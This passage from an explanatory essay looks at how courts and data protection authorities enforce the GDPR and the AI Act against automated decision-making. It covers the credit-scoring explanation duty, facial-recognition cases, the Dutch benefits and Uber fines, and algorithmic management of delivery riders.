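The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used in the decision. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, even if the system is complex. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. It also held that if CK's actual profile differed from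 the one the agency had shown her, the agency had to explain the difference.

Suppose our loan applicant writes to the credit agency, and it replies:

> We calculated your score with a recognised statistical method, using your payment history, address and other relevant information. We gave each factor appropriate weight. Further details of the calculation are a trade secret.

This would fail, because the agency could send the same letter to anyone. Adding three pages of coefficients wouldn't save it. A better reply might read:

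> On 3 March we gave your bank a score of 41 out of 100. An unpaid phone bill of €240, registered in November, lowered it most. Two recent credit applications lowered it slightly, and your four years at the same address raised it. We used no other information about you. Without the phone bill your score would have been 63. Your bank has told us that it normally refuses applicants who score below 55. If you paid the bill, or it isn't yours, you can send us proof and a member of staff will review the score.

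This explanation would probably satisfy the GDPR. She learns what information the agency used and which item led to the loan being refused, and she can dispute it. The agency has revealed the effect of one bill, but not its formula or its other weights.

A statement about what would have changed the result can leave out other reasons for it, because several changes might have raised her score above 55 and the agency chooses which one to mention. An agency that penalises young applicants could truthfully cite the phone bill and never mention age. The duty to describe the principles actually applied should prevent this, but she can't tell from the letter whether the agency has complied.

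### Trade secrets and checking the truth

The Court's treatment of trade secrets partly addresses that problem. A controller that considers some of the information secret, or finds that it includes other people's data, must give the disputed material to the DPA or the court rather than simply withhold it. The DPA or court then weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person sees. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when access would compromise a trade secret. A judge could therefore use the expert's list of other people's scores to check the agency's account without CK seeing the list.

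This is a sensible compromise, since the formula is worth money to the agency and of little use to most applicants. But someone has to complain first, and the judge or regulator needs the skill to test a scoring model. A controller that never claims secrecy and sends a plausible but incomplete letter may avoid scrutiny.

The Austrian DPA, the Datenschutzbehörde, followed up within two weeks by sending the financial services trade association a circular, *Besonderer Auskunftsanspruch im Rahmen von „Bonitätsscoring“* (2025). The DPA wrote that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that an answer had to address the individual case. It added that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

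PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to another credit agency in May 2025. The secrecy claim failed because the agency, despite repeated requests, never showed the court which information was secret. According to the court's earlier order in the case (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2024), the agency said that income, payment record and industry mattered most, and that it assumed younger people were more likely to default. This is more useful than "equal weighting". The man had been waiting for the information since 2018. The court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

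The duty to explain also applies when the automated decision is lawful. In the KSV1870 case, the energy supplier's system confirmed a customer's application and rejected it about a minute later. The Austrian DPA accepted that the supplier could rely on the contract exception but still reprimanded it for not explaining the decision, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The same month, September 2025, Hamburg's DPA fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate answers to people whose credit card applications it had rejected automatically.

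### The AI Act's right, and whether explanations help

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right to explanation, which covers some decisions that the GDPR's does not. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring or recruitment, to make a decision about a person. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision needn't be solely automated, so a bank whose loan officer really weighs the credit score with other evidence could owe an explanation under Article 86 but not under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

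Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, alongside the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. For credit scoring and recruitment, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but until the classification rules apply, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

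The content of the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is also unsettled. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a study of GDPR cases from across the EU, argues that the disputes over scope, content and competing interests raise similar questions for the AI Act. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is the obvious model for interpreting "clear and meaningful", but the Court based its reasoning on the right to contest a decision, which Article 86 does not contain.

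The evidence that explanations are often poor is stronger than the evidence that good ones help. The privacy group noyb coordinated access requests by 2,440 people to CRIF, another credit agency, and concluded that explanations of the scoring were often cursory or inadequate. noyb campaigns and litigates on the subject, and its volunteers aren't a random sample, but its conclusion matches what the Austrian courts found. The cases can't show whether a clear letter leads people to spot errors, or to win when they contest a decision, because courts and DPAs judge the text of an explanation and don't test what its reader understood. Researchers could run a trial in which they plant a mistake in the data behind a refusal, give applicants different versions of the letter, and count how many find the mistake.

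## How the rest of the GDPR was applied and what penalties followed

A loan applicant whose case falls outside Article 22 must rely on the duties the GDPR imposes on any controller. The lender needs a lawful ground to process her data, and a further justification if the data is sensitive. It must treat her fairly, keep her data accurate, collect no more than it needs, and assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna base their main thesis on cases where courts and data protection authorities enforced these duties.

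A DPA that finds a system has no lawful ground can stop it for everyone, including people who never knew about it. Unlike the human intervention that Article 22 offers, however, this does not require anyone to reconsider decisions already made.

### Lawful ground and consent

Software that identifies people by their faces uses biometric data, which the GDPR treats as sensitive. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, and controllers in the facial-recognition cases mostly claimed either explicit consent or a substantial public interest based on law.

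The French region of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur planned to test facial recognition at school entrances in Nice and Marseille. The software would compare each student's face with a database, and staff would admit or turn away the student depending on the result. Two NGOs and a parents' association sued, and in February 2020 the Marseille Administrative Court annulled the region's decision. It held that the students had not freely given informed consent, and that the schools could have checked badges and used ordinary cameras instead.

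Sweden's DPA fined an upper secondary school in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, for using facial recognition to record attendance. The Stockholm Administrative Court upheld the fine in June 2021. It accepted that the school could monitor attendance, but not with biometric data, and considered the students too dependent on the school to consent freely.

Both cases would have been harder to win under Article 22. The French region could have argued that staff at the gate were involved, and the Swedish school could have said that an entry in a register has little effect on anyone. Neither argument helps a controller that has no lawful ground for processing the data. In 2020, the Bulgarian DPA issued an opinion on a school that wanted to scan faces and temperatures at its door and refuse entry to anyone who declined. It said that consent would not be freely given, and that turning people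 away this way would also breach Article 22.

According to *Facial Recognition — Credit Scoring*, enforcers rejected consent every time a controller relied on it for live facial recognition. This left controllers with the public-interest exception, on which Spain and Denmark reached opposite results.

A Barcelona court had convicted two people of violently robbing a Mercadona supermarket and barred them from it for two years. Mercadona asked to enforce the ban with facial recognition, arguing that security guards could not realistically enforce it. The court refused, and in February 2021 the Court of Appeal of Barcelona agreed. Any public interest justification had to rest on a specific law, and Spain had no such law. Consent was not a valid basis either, because shoppers could not enter without giving it.

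In July 2021 the Spanish DPA fined Mercadona €2.5 million for a pilot that indiscriminately scanned customers in 48 supermarkets to find two people. The DPA found that the system served only Mercadona's private interests. The company also hadn't properly told customers how the system worked, assessed its risks or consulted the DPA beforehand.

In May 2019, the Danish DPA allowed the football club Brøndby IF to scan everyone entering its stadium in order to find about 50 banned spectators. The DPA accepted that the spectators' safety was a substantial public interest. The club had to put up clear signs, use strong encryption and not store images that did not match the list.

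Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna thought the two positions seemed to conflict directly. National law explains part of the conflict. Danish law lets the DPA authorise such processing for a substantial public interest, while the Spanish courts found no equivalent law to apply. Brøndby also received the regulator's conditions before it switched on the cameras. But a supermarket customer and a football fan undergo much the same scan, and whether it is lawful depends largely on national legislation. The GDPR's protection is therefore less uniform here than the school cases suggest.

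The FPF report also covers a case involving the Swedish police. In February 2021, the Swedish DPA fined them 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using Clearview AI, a search tool built on face images collected from the internet. The police had no right to process the biometric data in this way and had not assessed the risks. The case is weak evidence of what the GDPR achieves, because a separate EU directive governs police work.

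### Fairness in Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax administration flagged possible fraud in applications for childcare benefits using a program that took into account whether applicants had dual nationality. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Dutch Minister of Finance* dates the resulting €2.75 million fine to 25 November 2021. The Dutch data protection authority (DPA) called the processing "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" and said the administration should have deleted the nationality data, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The DPA's policy normally limited fines to €1 million per breach, but the DPA set that limit aside because the breaches were so severe, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*.

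The GDPR's general principle of fairness suits a case like this better than Article 22 does. Under Article 22, the DPA would have had to establish how much officials relied on the program's flags, and their involvement could have taken the system outside the article without making it any fairer. If nationality helped put families on a list, the list is discriminatory even if an official carefully investigates every family on it.

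Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna thought enforcers were increasingly using the fairness principle. The Dutch DPA has continued to treat biased risk scoring as a breach of the GDPR. In November 2024 it found that the student finance agency had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for grant abuse, according to DataGuidance's *AP finds DUO use of algorithms in education discriminatory*.

### Accuracy and safeguards for delivery riders

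In 2021 the Italian DPA fined two food-delivery companies, Deliveroo and Foodinho, roughly €2.5 million each over the programs that managed their riders. Article 22 applied, but so did one of its exceptions, so the companies could in principle make automated decisions about riders. However, their safeguards were inadequate, and neither company had verified that its program's decisions were accurate.

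The DPAs' joint guidelines supplement the minimum safeguards in Article 22(3) with regular checks of the data for bias and procedures to prevent errors. A rider whose app wrongly records him as absent can contest the resulting loss of work only if he notices the mistake, but a company that tests its records may find it even if he doesn't. Since these were Article 22 cases, they don't support the claim that people were protected where the article didn't apply, but they do show that a controller relying on a valid exception still has many duties.

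The Italian DPA also relied on labour law. Deliveroo set riders' pay, assigned their shifts and supplied their working tools, so the DPA treated the relationship as employment. Italian law prohibits platforms from excluding workers, or reducing their opportunities, because they turned down jobs. Deliveroo's program had done this to some riders, so the DPA held that the company had also breached the GDPR's principle of lawfulness and its article on employment.

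A Bologna labour court had reached a similar result in December 2020 without relying on the GDPR. Deliveroo's ranking program, Frank, deducted points from riders who missed a booked shift, and riders with fewer points got worse access to future work. Frank did not distinguish between riders who were ill or on strike and those who simply hadn't turned up. The court held that this was discriminatory under Italian labour law and reached no direct conclusion on Article 22.

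### A bank that analysed its callers' emotions

The best example for FPF's thesis emerged as Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna were finishing the report, and they included it in their *Conclusion*. A Hungarian bank used an AI system to analyse recordings of customers' phone calls. The system was supposed to detect and measure the callers' emotions so that staff could call back the most upset and impatient first.

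In February 2022 the Hungarian DPA concluded early in its analysis that the system made no direct decisions, because the bank or its employees decided what to do with the results. It therefore didn't examine Article 22. It still found that the bank had breached the principles of lawfulness, transparency and purpose limitation (using data only for the purposes for which the bank collected it). The bank had also failed in its duties to inform customers, respect their right to object, build data protection into the system and take responsibility for its compliance. The DPA fined the bank more than €650,000 and gave it 60 days to bring the processing into line with the GDPR.

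The later SCHUFA judgment probably wouldn't change the analysis much. A DPA could now argue that the emotion score was itself a decision, but it would still have to show that a later callback significantly affected a customer. Most people would object more to a bank secretly measuring their anger than to their place in the callback queue, and the GDPR's general duties directly address that objection.

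### Orders, fines and the word "effectively"

In almost all the cases where DPAs found automated decision-making unlawful, they issued orders as well as fines, according to the overview that ComplexDiscovery reprinted. Some orders required a controller to stop a practice, and others to delete illegally collected data or stop collecting it. The Finnish DPA ordered the lender Svea Ekonomi to correct how it assessed applicants.

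An order often helps the people affected more than a fine does. A bank can pay €650,000 and keep using a system that earns it more than that, but it can't lawfully keep using the system unchanged once a DPA has told it to change it. Courts can also stop a system without imposing a fine, as the Marseille court did when it annulled the school trials. FPF has fairly good evidence for the word "effectively" if it means that enforcers could stop or change unlawful systems once a case reached them.

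The fines are weaker evidence of deterrence. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. Mercadona's annual sales exceed €20 billion, so its fine was about 0.01% of sales. The €2.75 million childcare fine was a Dutch record, but one part of the state paid it to another. It also came ten months after the Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

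The same tax administration received a further fine of €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to the National Center for Personal Data Protection's *Fine in the amount of 3,7 million euros*. Neither fine seems to have fixed its systems. Four years after the childcare fine, the DPA doubted the lawfulness of more than 50 of the administration's algorithms, according to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025). The administration considers "unlawful" an exaggeration because the DPA had raised questions but had not made a formal finding.

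FPF's selection of published cases also makes enforcement look more frequent than it is. The Dutch DPA imposed fines in 0.03% of cases from 2018 to 2023, according to EDPB statistics reported in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. This low rate doesn't by itself prove weak enforcement, because many complaints are minor and a regulator can resolve others with a letter. But a company deciding in 2022 whether to rebuild an unlawful system had little reason to expect a heavy penalty.

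### The Uber fine of 2026

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch DPA announced that it had fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about its drivers. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's DPA imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

The case began in France, where the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers and added to the complaint in 2021, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French DPA. Under the GDPR, the DPA of the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases, and Uber's is in Amsterdam. The Dutch DPA opened its investigation in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

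The decision covers events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when customers' ratings fell too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the accounts permanently. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

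The Dutch DPA found that no human took part in these decisions. It considered even the temporary deactivations significant because drivers lost their Uber income during them. By contrast, the Amsterdam District Court had held in 2021 that short blocks had no lasting effect. The DPA also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

The DPA calculated the fine from Uber's 2025 turnover. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) puts that turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum fine was about €1.78 billion. PPC Land calculates that the fine was 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the maximum. The published summaries don't divide the fine between the automated decisions and the poor information. Because the DPA used the 2025 figure, Uber's growth after the violations ended raised the maximum,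 so a slow procedure can make a fine larger.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that low ratings had led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, therefore overstates the amount per person affected. The GDPR makes the number of people affected relevant to a fine, so a court will need the full count, which the DPA has not published.

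The two sides also disagree about the facts. The DPA found that software alone permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated such decisions. However, DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) paraphrases Uber as saying it no longer deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which implies that it once did. The wording may be the newspaper's rather than Uber's. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* predicts that the appeal will test this disagreement. Uber's records of who closed each account, and when, would be the best evidence.

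Uber also says it ended the practices years ago and now provides human review and a way to dispute suspensions, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). The European Data Protection Board confirms that the violations have stopped, which probably explains why its summary mentions a fine but no corrective order. Ending the violations is a reason to reduce the fine but not to waive it, since the drivers had already lost the income.

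By 8 October 2026 Uber had appealed, and no court had given a final ruling. A reduction in the fine is quite possible. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was still being challenged.

If the findings are upheld, they confirm FPF's conclusions that DPAs enforce Article 22 as a prohibition and that a loss of income makes a decision significant. The same French complaint had already led the Dutch DPA to fine Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. The transfers had little to do with automated decisions, but the first fine supports the wider claim about the rest of the GDPR, because it enforced an ordinary duty of transparency more than two and a half years before the DPA penalised the deactivations.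 Uber is contesting both fines.

Enforcement could be slow. The Dutch DPA reached its decision on Uber's automated deactivations about six years after the complaint and about four years after Uber had stopped them. The investigation may have prompted Uber to stop, but the published accounts don't explain why it did. The school cases moved faster partly because each involved a single country and a simple system. Companies like Uber manage workers across many countries from one headquarters, and drivers in all those countries depend on the same lead regulator.

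The fine also does not make up for the drivers' lost earnings, because the money goes to the Dutch state. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.
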